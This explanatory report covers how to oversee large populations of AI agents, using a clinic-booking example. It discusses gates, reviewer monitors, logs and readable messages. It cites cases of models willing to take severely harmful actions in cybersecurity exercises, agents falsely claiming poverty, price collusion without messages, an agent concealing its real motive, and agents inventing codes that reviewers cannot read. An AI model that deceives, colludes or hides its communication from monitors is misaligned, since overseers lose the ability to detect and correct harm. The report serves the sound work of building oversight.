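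When Anthropic simulated elements of the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training made a big difference, but an operator with 1,000 agents could not rely on it alone. Each incident involved a single agent, so the figures don't measure how a group would behave.

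Akkil and colleagues cite three theoretical results to argue that training and filtering can't guarantee safety by themselves:

- Wolf and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour before developers train it to be safe, some prompt of limited length can still bring that behaviour out. Making a behaviour rare is therefore not the same as removing it.
- Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argued that no program can decide, for every possible output, whether its meaning is acceptable. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.
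- Ball and colleagues (2025) proved that filtering prompts reliably would take an impractical amount of computing, provided that some standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

These results concern the worst case. They don't give a failure rate for any particular model or filter, or show that a dangerous prompt is likely to appear by accident in messages between agents. An imperfect filter can also be useful. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop, but existing tools find many endless loops.

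The proofs also aren't about populations. Akkil and colleagues believe the gap left by training and filtering matters most in long-running groups, because such groups keep meeting conditions nobody tested. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorems. The theorems do support adding limits that work even when the model and the filter have both failed.

### How a runtime gate blocks an action

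A runtime gate checks facts in a record, so it doesn't have to interpret messages. Suppose an agent at the clinic tries to get another patient's 9 a.m. appointment for its own patient.

1. The model writes a tool call that would move the other patient to 3 p.m. At this point the calendar is unchanged.
2. The harness sends the call to the gate, which looks up the conditions for moving an appointment. The clinic has set two: the new time must be free, and the patient who has to move must have agreed.
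3. The gate checks the calendar and finds that 3 p.m. is free. It then checks the consent record and finds no agreement. The agent may have written that the patient agreed, but the gate looks only at the record.
4. The gate refuses the call, so the other patient keeps the 9 a.m. appointment.
5. The agent receives the reason. It can ask the patient, look for another time or refer the case to a member of staff.
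6. The software logs the attempt, including the condition that failed.

Gates in Emergence World work on the same principle. They restrict some tools to a particular place and require the other agent's consent for some social actions. If a condition isn't met, the software blocks the call regardless of what the agent thinks or says.

Microsoft uses this approach for an agent that looks after cloud services. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that having people review the agent's actions makes it safer but limits its autonomy, while giving it permanent access rights preserves its autonomy but increases the risk. A compromise is to have the software around the model enforce limits and let the agent work freely within them.

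A gate works only if its conditions prevent the harm. The gate for arson in Emergence World checked that the agent was near the building, which did not protect anyone. Operators also have to make sure that their gates are actually in place. In the cybersecurity exercises, the prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both the operational failure and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Operators can catch such errors by having a harmless test program attempt each forbidden action before the agents start.

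Even if each agent stays within its own limit, the agents together may also do far too much. If the clinic lets each of its 50 agents move three appointments a day, together they can move 150, perhaps the whole calendar. A second gate should count moves across all agents and block any beyond, say, 15 a day. Spending, file deletions and messages to the public need shared limits too. Once the agents reach a shared limit, the software can pause that kind of action while other work continues.

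Gates also have drawbacks. Somebody has to think of each dangerous action in advance, and a strict condition can block an urgent case that deserves an exception. Gates suit actions that are easy to define and hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and changes to access rights. A reviewer usually has to judge whether an email is misleading or a booking is fair.

### Agents that review other agents

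A reviewing agent can read every message and action and judge them in context. Large populations need both live and offline reviewers. A live reviewer examines an action before it happens and can block it, but it has to be quick. An offline reviewer works afterwards and has time to compare many actions, but it can only limit the damage.

The model that has just done the work needs the least extra computation to review it, because the processed conversation is still in memory. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic follow each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what the harm would be, whether it refused, how urgently a person should look at the conversation, and why.

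With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. These rates are close to those in the illustration. However, they measure agreement with another classifier, not how many harmful conversations both missed. The method also looks for misuse by people, so the figures may not hold for messages between agents. Still, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and a priority score is useful when there are too many alarms to read.

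Self-assessment is weak as the only form of review, because an agent that misunderstands a situation may also misjudge its own behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to as well. Anderson recommends that reviewers always run on a different model, ideally from another family. In terms of the table, the aim is to make the reviewers' errors as unrelated as possible. Even different models can share blind spots, so an operator should measure how often they miss the same cases.

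Anthropic tested several reviewers on the cybersecurity incidents after the fact. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. The offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning, also caught two but missed the most serious one. These differences are a good reason to use more than one kind of reviewer. The live monitors' success is only moderately reassuring, because Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it introduced those monitors.

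A reviewer assigned to one agent may also see nothing wrong while the group does harm. At the clinic, each agent might move only one appointment, but all the moved appointments might belong to patients who booked by phone. Someone has to compare outcomes across agents, for instance by counting the appointments moved each day for each group of patients, which doesn't require a language model.

Stopping agents one at a time can fail in a similar way. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction, and Anderson cites work showing that individually corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible. Suppose the clinic pauses an agent during a doubtful rebooking, and another agent picks up the unfinished job from a shared task list. Every agent has obeyed, but the rebooking goes ahead. An instruction to stop therefore has to apply to the task as well as to the agent.

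None of this works well if reviewers can't understand what agents write to one another, so readable messages are a condition of review.

### When the population supervises itself

Agents can also make rules for one another and act against those that break them. This kind of supervision grows with the population and uses the information agents have about their own work.

The 50 agents in Y Combinator's experiment, all running GPT-6.1 Sol, had one instruction: "Build a thriving civilization." They set up a simple government with written rules, permits, appointed operators and a ledger for rationing food. An agent called Ada became the leader because she was first in the directory. Others asked her for approval, and she wrote a plan for the colony in a shared folder.

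Impressively, the agents created all this without being told to, but it didn't make them thrive. They spent the three hours in crowded shelters, short of food. They cut down almost every tree they could reach from their starting point within 90 seconds, far too quickly for any committee to object. Ada's position is also a concern, because being at the top of a list is no evidence of good judgement. An operator who wants the agents to have a leader should choose one deliberately and provide a way to replace it.

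Agents may also be reluctant to discipline each other. Rehm's voters almost always refused to remove a named agent from the overfished lake. Survival was at stake there, so agents might be more willing to suspend a member that breaks the rules, but it would be unwise to count on that. The agents also run on the same few models, so they may all accept something that people would not. Self-government seems best suited to procedures and small disputes, with outside limits on anything that affects people.

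### Keeping records and deciding what a person sees

Software outside the agents should record what each agent did, when, with which permissions and with what result. Agents should not be able to edit or delete this log. Emergence World logs every action, line of dialogue, vote and change to an agent's memory. The audit that caught agents there falsely claiming to be poor depended on such records, because the agents' own accounts would have hidden the deception.

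Logs let an operator ask new questions later, although they don't prevent anything. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and was discovered in August. If the company had kept only the conversations that looked suspicious at the time, it might never have discovered the incident. But a complete log can contain a lot of private information, so a clinic would have to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

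People have to review a small part of this material, and there are several sensible ways to choose it. One is to require their approval for serious actions, which a gate can identify by type, whether or not a reviewer finds them suspicious. If one action in 1,000 in the illustration could do lasting harm, people would receive 1,800 requests in 30 hours. At 30 seconds each, these would take 15 hours to review, which two or three people working in shifts could manage.

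Another option is to send people the alarms that two different reviewers agree on, most urgent first. Along with a score, an alarm at the clinic should show which appointment would move, which patients that would affect, the relevant records and what will happen if nobody answers. An action that can't be undone should stay blocked until someone decides.

People should also check some ordinary actions chosen at random, because this can reveal common problems that the reviewers have learned to ignore or never knew about. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one bad action. If a person checks 3,000 random actions and finds nothing wrong, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. At 30 seconds per action, that takes 25 hours. To measure how much the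 automatic reviewers miss, the operator can add known bad examples to the logs and count how many the reviewers flag.

Approval loses its value when people agree to everything. If staff approve 1,800 requests and refuse none, either the requests didn't need approval or nobody is reading them. Occasionally inserting a request that should obviously be refused would show whether staff are reading them.

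### How Anthropic supervised 1,000 agents

The opening illustration is close in size and length to a real run in which 1,000 of Anthropic's agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the run's length as about 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. All the agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

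According to Martin, the agents received only the statements to prove, the results carried over from the earlier proof, the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the usual route. Helpers were to ask the lead agent if a task was unclear. The researchers gave no other advice on organisation or mathematics, though the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

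After claiming a task in the shared database, a helper wrote its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It worked on its own branch, a separate copy of the project, and used Lean's tools to find mistakes. It then asked to merge the proof into the main version, and an automatic grader checked it.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on its own small virtual machine without internet access. The sandbox's only connection was to a gateway, which passed on calls to the model and requests to the shared files and database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed every action.

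The separate machines made the team more reliable as well as safer, because an agent that runs out of memory stops only itself, whereas agents sharing one machine had halted whole runs. The gateway lets agents share their work. It also gives an operator one place to record or cut off communication, because all the agents' outside requests pass through it.

Nobody could have supervised this team by reading its output. The agents produced about two billion tokens, which would take one person about 100,000 hours to read, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The finished proof was a seventh as long as the earlier one but still had nearly two million lines.

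People could know the proof was correct without reading it, because they only had to make sure that the definitions and final statement meant what they were supposed to mean, and Lean could check the rest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the earlier proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and had no unproved gaps, which a computer can also confirm. Supervision is much easier when people can write a short specification and a machine can test a long result against it. A clinic can do this for some requirements, such as never booking two patients into one slot, but it has no equivalent of Lean for deciding whose need is greater.

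The run shows that checking every command doesn't prevent 1,000 agents from finishing a very difficult project. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same layers would contain agents that had a reason to misbehave. Agents proving theorems have little to gain from harming anyone, and these agents had no way to contact the public. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment. Agents that send emails or spend money need a gateway that lets some requests out, and deciding which ones is the hard part. A useful next test would keep the same layers, give agents limited contact with simulated customers, and compare what the classifier, the monitor and people reviewing a sample each find.

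### Identities, reputation, liability and separate markets

In Anthropic's experiment, one company controlled every agent and the machines they ran on. When agents from many owners interact, nobody has that control, and the operator may not know how many owners there are. On Moltbook, for example, many accounts shared an owner. Researchers have proposed ways to hold agents and their owners responsible in such settings, but these methods have had little testing at scale.

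*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents that would link actions to particular agents and the people behind them, shape how agents interact, and help detect and repair harm. An agent's identity could work like a number plate. Other agents wouldn't need the owner's name, but the clinic could find out who was responsible after a serious incident. Recording the agent's model, harness and permissions would also help, since a change to any of them can alter its behaviour. The main objection is privacy, because the same identifier could let a company follow a patient's agent from the clinic to a pharmacy and an insurer.

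A lasting identity makes reputation possible. The clinic could let agents with a good record make simple swaps at once, and check newcomers more carefully. But a record from before a change of model may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves now, and ratings from other agents may reward agreeableness more than honesty. Reputation could also harm people. Darius and colleagues' study of the systemic risks of interacting agents includes a scenario of implicit social scoring in social welfare. Something similar could happen at the clinic if agents avoided swaps with a patient's agent because the patient had often cancelled when ill. Any reputation should therefore depend on the agent's own conduct, and patients should be able to see and challenge it.

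Liability would make someone pay for the harm an agent causes, which would give owners a reason to test their agents and limit what they can do. Assigning liability is fairly simple when one agent deletes a file, but harder when the harm comes from agents interacting. The sellers that matched prices to the penny sent no messages, and each could say that it had merely responded to the market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), which Anderson quotes, warns of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". A platform might have to share the cost in such cases, since it sets the rules and can see all the agents. That would encourage it to watch for group behaviour, but it could also discourage small platforms from opening.

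Agents could also trade in a market separated from the ordinary economy, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a sandbox economy in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They classify agent markets by whether people design them or they arise on their own, and by whether they are sealed off from the human economy or exchange freely with it. They expect that without intervention, a vast agent economy will arise on its own, with few barriers between it and the human economy.

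At the clinic, each patient's agent might receive ten points a month to bid for convenient times. Patients couldn't buy points, so rich patients couldn't use their money to outbid others. Urgent cases would stay outside the market. The software would hold all swaps until the evening, check that no patient had lost an appointment without agreeing, and then update the calendar. If the bidding went wrong, the clinic could cancel that day's swaps before they affected anyone.

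This kind of barrier limits how far damage spreads, but the agents inside can still behave badly. Darius and colleagues examine risks in an energy market, including herding, where trading agents all move in the same direction, and collusion without explicit agreement. The barrier also makes the market less useful, because trades that take effect only in the evening can't help a patient who needs to swap this morning. The clinic could start with one doctor's calendar and a few swaps a day, and open the market further only if patients who never use an agent wait no longer than before.

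## Keeping agents' messages readable by people

Agents have little reason to keep their messages readable for a reviewer. Suppose one of the clinic's booking agents writes "The patient in the 9 a.m. slot is willing to move to any afternoon this week." After a few hundred such messages, the agents might write "9>pm ok" instead. If the other agents understand it, the short version gets patients booked just as well and uses fewer tokens.

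A simple formula shows why the short version tends to win. Let an agent's reward be

R = S − λn

where S is its success at the task, n the number of tokens in its messages and λ the cost of one token. If a 40-token sentence and a 10-token code lead to the same success, the code earns 30λ more, however small λ is. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a person can read the message. The saving also multiplies in a population, because every recipient has to process the message too. If 1,000 agents each send 100 messages a day to ten others, full sentences take 4 million tokens to write and 40 million to read. The code takes 1 million and 10 million.

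Some developers already penalise length in training. Meta penalised its model Muse Spark for excessive reasoning, and the model learned to compress its reasoning, according to deeplearning.ai's *Meta Pivots From Open Weights, Big Pharma Bets On AI, Regulatory Patchwork*. This example concerns one model's reasoning rather than messages between agents, but monitors often read reasoning as well.

People shorten their messages in the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly described the same abstract figures. One description began as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended as "the ice skater". In similar experiments with drawings, people outside the pair couldn't understand the final drawings. Having to talk to strangers keeps people's language from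 drifting too far, but agents that talk only to one another don't have that constraint.

### Invented signals and the 2017 negotiation bots

Researchers first studied invented languages in agents that started with no language. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) survey this field in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. Agents built by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley developed a roughly grammatical language and something like body language, as Templeton describes in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) studies how language emerges among agents that must cooperate to forage.

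Unlike those agents, Facebook's negotiation bots started out with English. In 2017 the company's researchers trained bots on human conversations about dividing up books, hats and balls, then let them practise with each other. When both sides kept learning, their messages drifted into repetitive, broken English, because the reward depended on the deal and not on the grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let only one side learn and kept its partner's model fixed. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm.

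### How agents that know English invent a language

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, tested whether agents that already know English would replace it without any further training. Their main scenario concerns a Veyru, an imaginary cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill. It works as follows:

1. A stranger at the scene can observe the symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. A doctor on the phone knows the medicine but can't see the patient.
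2. The stranger describes the symptoms, the doctor gives instructions, and the stranger reports how the Veyru responds.
3. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long to communicate.
4. Between rounds, the agents can hold a "postmortem", in which they discuss what happened and agree on how to word things next time.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents shortened an instruction from a full English sentence to "@D8fB" over several rounds, though nobody had told them to use a code and they had nothing to hide. The other agent understood the shortened instruction and acted on it.

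People could not understand the new languages, but the languages were compositional, meaning that parts of a message carry parts of its meaning. For instance, agents describing four colours and four sounds would need 16 codes if each combination had its own, but only eight if each colour and each sound had its own symbol. With separate symbols, they could also describe combinations they had never met. The languages were also morphologically productive, so agents could build new words from existing parts, as English speakers do with "un-" and "-able". This structure should make translation easier, because a dictionary of the parts would also cover new messages.

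Good results at a task don't show that the agents' code is orderly or that anyone could easily translate it. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of agents invented codes over 200 rounds, with different ways of storing what they learned. In the last 50 rounds, pairs that used a board in their environment were right 83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But their topographic similarity, which measures whether similar things get similar messages, was close to zero, so they had probably memorised a list. Pairs with a codebook of slots had a clear structure after 50 rounds, when the first symbol nearly always indicated colour, but they finished at only 53% accuracy. Each condition had only three runs.

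Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that pressure to be efficient, a strong model and access to the postmortem were all essential for a new language to emerge. An ordinary population could easily have all three if its operator limits spending on tokens, buys the best model available and lets the agents discuss how to work better.

Learning a language was easier for agents than inventing one. New agents learned it by seeing it used, and so did agents running on weaker models that could not have invented it. An operator therefore can't rely on weaker models to keep messages readable if even one strong agent introduces a code. At the clinic, that agent could be one a patient brings from outside.

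The rescue has only two roles, and slow communication has much worse consequences there than it would in most office work. The rescue shows what agents can do under pressure, but not how often a large population would do it. Some evidence comes from less controlled settings. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, cites an investigation of an attack on the company Hugging Face, which found that the agents involved had developed shorthand and rules to coordinate. On public forums for agents, some agents have also proposed languages meant to be hard for people to oversee.

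### Plain words with private meanings

A message can consist entirely of English words and still be hard to understand. A second Emergence World study followed eight small populations over days and weeks, again without telling agents to invent expressions or rewarding them for it. In one world, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents in another used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others could look up an agent's past conduct, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

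Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, quotes one agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The remark presumably means that three independent reviewers criticised the paper and each review improved it. A supervisor who didn't know the expression would be unlikely to work that out. Satya Nitta of Emergence AI similarly distinguished observability from understandability.

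In the worst case, people could not understand half of the agents' messages, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). The headline exaggerates, since Baronchelli notes that nobody has shown that these agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. The researchers ran each world only once, so it is unclear how often such expressions would appear again. Downes adds that there was less slang when the agents ran on different models, which might be a small advantage of mixing models.

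A strange phrase at least warns the reader that something is missing. A phrase that seems clear is more dangerous. Suppose the clinic's agents share notes about patients:

1. At first, agents write "flexible" only when a patient has agreed to move an appointment.
2. One agent writes it about a patient who books by phone, then moves the appointment. Nobody complains to the agents, because this patient has no agent.
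3. Other agents see that moving "flexible" patients causes no trouble, and start using the word in the same way.
4. After a month, "flexible" in practice means "no agent will object".

A supervisor who reads "Moved a flexible patient to Thursday" would think everything was in order. But the meaning of "flexible" has shifted through repeated use, much as populations in the naming game settled on a word without anyone choosing it. No agent has to plan the shift or even notice it. Although people can still read the messages, the communication isn't legible, because the agents no longer act on the plain meaning.

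### Compact symbols and messages without words

Messages can also be unreadable by design. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had models invent compact languages for reasoning. Each language has a short card that lists its symbols, grammar and rules of use. A model sees a few dozen solved questions and invents several languages, then answers new questions in each. The program selects answers first for correctness and then for brevity, and the model uses the selected answers to revise the languages. The best languages carry over unchanged to the next round. To answer a real question, the model reads a summary of each language and chooses one or combines several.

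Across seven sets of questions, the method cut the number of tokens the models generated to between a third and a sixth of the usual amount, with about the same accuracy. The main count leaves out tokens that the model reads, including the cards, so the full saving is probably smaller. The "agents" were separate calls to a model that proposed and criticised languages, rather than a population sharing an environment. According to the lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages*, the method doesn't take human readability into account. Some of the languages stayed fairly close to ordinary language, though, and a search that also rewarded readability could have favoured those.

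Models can even read compressed text without practice. According to arxiviq's summary, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* describes a method that shortens text by up to 72.1% while preserving 99.5% of its meaning. Models from different families can read the result, but people can't.

Agents can also communicate without text. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Normally the sender turns its hidden states into words, and the receiver turns the words back into numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this conversion the language bottleneck. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. The sender passes on the hidden states from its last layer, a small trained adapter rescales them, and the receiver processes them in place of a message's words. After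 the researchers trained the system to compress these messages, it ran up to 24 times faster and still performed competitively. They present the work as a feasibility study.

Hidden states might also carry information that words leave out. Wenzel (2026) tested this in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into simpler features. A classifier identified the concept behind a message 99.4% of the time from these features, but only 80.4% from text. When Wenzel turned hidden states into text and back, different features replaced 88% of the original ones.

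Despite this loss, agents that exchanged text did at least as well as agents that exchanged hidden states on every task Wenzel tried. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly concern the form of a message rather than the meaning the task requires. Harder tasks might give a different result. For now, speed is a stronger reason to exchange hidden states than richer communication.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Wenzel found that a simple way of converting states between different models lowered performance by 3 to 10 percentage points, which would matter at a clinic where patients bring agents from several companies. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a separate channel for each task, and using one on a different task brought no detectable benefit. It also warns that hidden states may contain sensitive information even though people can't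 read them. A clinic that switched to such a channel could be sending medical details with no way to check.

### When agents stop sending messages

When agents stop sending messages, the problem is different because there is nothing to translate. In the building game, the evolved constitution nearly eliminated messages and gifts. Output rose, but a supervisor had much less to read.

The agents' silence in that game was fairly harmless because the seven rules were public and specific enough for a person to work out what an agent would do next without any messages. The silence of Anthropic's price-matching sellers was worse, since they were told only to maximise profit and nothing in writing revealed the price they would settle on. People can more easily accept a silent population of agents when they can predict its behaviour from its rules and check the results.

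Agents can also pass on information through anything that some of them can change and others can observe, including calendars, file names and the timing of requests. The sellers used the public price board. At the clinic, an agent might briefly reserve the 8 a.m. slot whenever it wanted the others to leave its patient's doctor alone.

The operator can test whether agents are coordinating through a shared record by running a copy of the system in which they see one another's changes late. If their choices then stop matching, they were using the record to coordinate. This may be innocent, as when agents in *Worse Together* used a shared calendar and patient notes to avoid conflicts, so the operator also has to check the outcome, such as whether patients who phone are waiting longer.

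Making agents explain every action would not necessarily help people understand them. For example, the agent that proposed a performance contest in Anthropic's rewriting conflict gave the others a neutral reason and kept its real one private.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best-tested remedy is to remove the conditions that produce new languages. In GlossoGen, these conditions were pressure to be efficient and a chance to agree on conventions. An operator could stop penalizing agents for long messages and have a person read the discussions where they agree on how to write. This would increase the computing bill and might slow the agents' improvement, because those discussions also help them work better. The evidence comes from small groups, and removing the conditions may not help once a language exists, because newcomers can learn it by seeing it used.

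#### Requiring plain language or training for it

A rule in the constitution could require full sentences and ordinary words, and a runtime gate could reject messages that break it. The gate would easily catch "@D8fB", but it would let "flexible" through. Using another model to judge readability is also risky, since models can read compressed text that people can't. The model's ratings should therefore have to match those of human readers on a sample. None of these experiments tested such a rule in a population.

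Training can reward readability directly. With a score L that is 1 for a readable message and 0 for an unreadable one, the reward becomes

R = S − λn + μL

where μ is the value of being readable. In the earlier example, the full sentence costs 30λ more than the code, so it wins only if μ is greater than 30λ. A small bonus for readability will fail if tokens are expensive. The bonus can also reward messages that merely look clear, so the score should depend on whether readers understand what the agents go on to do.

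Having agents practise with a partner whose language stays fixed takes fewer resources, and it worked for pairs of negotiation bots. In a large population, some agents could regularly work with people or with fresh copies of the model that have never seen the group's messages. Those agents would then have to explain any private term or stop using it. This larger arrangement is untested, and the explanations would take time.

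#### Translating

Agents can keep their shorthand if people have a way to translate it. Boldt and Mortensen (2026), in *Communicating in Emergent Language with an Induced Morphological Phrasebook*, work on deriving phrasebooks for languages that agents invent. Another option is to build the translation into the language. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes agents from two Belgian universities that invented vocabularies for 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wines to planets outside the solar system. Each word corresponds to a typical pattern in the data, so people can look up what it refers to. This works well for measurements, but words like "flexible" and "urgent" don't correspond to sensor readings.

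A phrasebook also goes out of date as the agents' language changes, and a wrong translation may be worse than none because people will trust it. The operator would have to keep checking translations against what the agents do.

#### Testing whether a reader can predict actions

The most direct test is to show people some messages and ask what the agents will do next. Suppose a member of the clinic's staff and a model trained on past logs each predict whether an agent will move an appointment, first without the agents' messages and then with them. The results might look like this:

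| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Member of staff** | 60% correct | 65% correct |
| **Model trained on past logs** | 62% correct | 90% correct |

The messages improve the model's predictions by 28 points, so they contain useful information. They improve the staff member's predictions by only five points, so most of that information isn't reaching people. If neither improved, the messages might contain no useful information, and the agents might be coordinating in some other way. The predictions made without messages are needed as a baseline, because someone who always guesses "no move" will usually be right if moves are rare.

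The operator can then look for the words responsible. In a copy of the system, the operator could replace "flexible" with "has agreed to move" in every message. If agents act on the plain meaning, this should change very little. If they start checking for consent or stop moving patients, the original word had a private meaning. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* suggests a similar test for hidden states, comparing the real message with one from a different case to see whether the result depends on the message's content.

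These tests take people's time and need repeating as the agents' language changes. They also work better for routine choices than for rare, serious ones, where there are few examples to predict. Nobody has tried the staff test in a large population of agents.

#### Logging shared state

A log of what agents change, such as appointments, payments and permissions, is useful even if every message is unreadable or missing. The credit ledger in the first Emergence World study served this purpose in populations of ten agents. The log has to cover the whole environment, not just the chat. It takes up storage and reduces privacy, but its main weakness is that it shows what happened and not why. For example, it can show that phone patients keep losing their slots, but not that the word "flexible" is the reason.

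### Does efficiency justify unreadable channels?

Xie and Alanwar give a good argument for letting machines use their own channels. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, and they see no reason for agents, which have no such limit, to keep to that speed. In an early 2025 demonstration, two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds once they detected that they were both machines. Xie and Alanwar would keep language for a model's exchanges with the outside world and for the vocabulary it shares with people, but not as its internal representation. They accept that this makes models harder to audit. Nobody can directly read a single model's internal states either, so an unreadable link between two parts of one system may not make auditing much harder.

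Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) gives three reasons to be cautious about unreadable messages. They make it harder to detect collusion and cheating, they make it harder to find out how a group reached its answer, and they prevent a person from taking over an agent's job. A receptionist at the clinic who had to replace a failed agent would need to understand what it had already arranged. The savings from unreadable messages go mainly to the operator, while patients bear much of the risk.

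The savings may also be modest. If messages account for a share s of total compute and the new channel reduces their compute by a factor of k, the total falls by s(1 − 1/k). With messages at 10% of the total, a sixfold reduction saves 8.3% and a 24-fold reduction only 9.6%. Compressing the agents' reasoning could save far more. If reasoning makes up 70% of the total, a threefold to sixfold reduction would save 47% to 58%. But some monitors rely on that reasoning, so the largest savings could mean losing the most useful evidence.

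Letting agents communicate in a form people can't read is easiest to defend when a machine can check the result, the messages carry no private information, and the agents can't do anything serious before the check. Agents proving theorems in a sandbox come close to meeting these conditions, because the proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof whatever the agents said while writing it. Agents that move patients' appointments don't come close, so full sentences are probably worth the extra tokens for them, at least until a population using a channel that uses fewer tokens has passed a prediction test with the clinic's own staff.

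## Judging whether simulated results carry over to real use

The clinic will probably simulate 500 booking agents before giving them access to its calendar. The simulation only helps if the real agents then behave in much the same way, and many published experiments have flaws that make this doubtful. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit, updated in September 2026, of 576 simulations from 350 papers, all of which used language models to study group behaviour, such as cooperation or the spread of rumours. The researchers checked the simulations against the six principles that PIMMUR stands for.

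| Principle | Example of a simulation that breaks it | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile:** agents differ from one another | Agents in a friendship network have only a name and a number of friends, so the model's taste in names affects who becomes popular | 85.4% |
| **Interaction:** agents respond to one another | One agent reads that ten others chose answer A, but the others don't exist | 92.6% |
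| **Memory:** agents retain what has happened | Each agent in a rumour chain only rewords the last message | 83.5% |
| **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't dictate the result | Agents in a study of fake news have instructions to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| **Unawareness:** agents don't know what the study is about | The prompt lists who is whose friend or enemy, and the model recognises a famous theory | 37.7% |
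| **Realism:** claims about people rest on data about people | The researchers compare their results only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six principles. These percentages are probably too high, because they leave out cases where a paper gave too little detail to judge.

To test unawareness, the researchers showed six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked what the study was about. The models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 91% of public goods games and similar experiments, but only 25% of open-ended agent societies, of which there were ten. In a pilot with 39 papers, older models guessed correctly in 50.8% of cases, so newer models may be better at recognising experiments.

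The six models also classified 50.6% of the prompts as containing instructions that could steer agents towards the expected result. This figure is much less certain. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28% of the simulations, while Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73%. The models' judgments also matched human judgments only moderately on a sample that both rated, partly because the models flagged personality traits that people considered a legitimate part of the design.

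### Rerunning five experiments without the flaws

The researchers then reran five of the experiments. In the fake news study, 30 agents had been told to favour information that matched their existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the share who believed the fake news from 56% to 33%. In the rumour chain, agents had been told to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the message degraded faster, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the result when agents were told to be inaccurate.

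Another experiment tested balance theory, which predicts, for instance, that two friends will share their enemies. In groups of three, agents repeatedly decided whether to like or dislike one another. When the prompt listed all their relationships, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often named the theory in their reasoning. When agents had different personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced. An agent whose two friends disliked each other typically remarked on the tension and kept both friends.

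Agents also followed the majority less often when they had to learn its opinion from conversation instead of reading a count. But the fifth result held up. A few agents in a growing network still collected far more friends than the rest, even after the researchers hid each agent's friend count.

These reruns show that a single sentence in a prompt can produce much of what looks like group behaviour. We can't use them to estimate how many of the 576 findings would fail, because the researchers deliberately chose experiments that broke either minimal control or unawareness, and used models as old as GPT-3.5.

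### Which flaws matter for AI agents

The researchers say the six principles apply to studies that make claims about people, not to studies of machine groups in their own right. If the clinic will run 500 copies of one agent, a simulation with identical agents is accurate. Showing an agent how many others support each option imitates human social life poorly, but it is the right test if the clinic's software will display that count. An operator should replace human data with logs from real agents.

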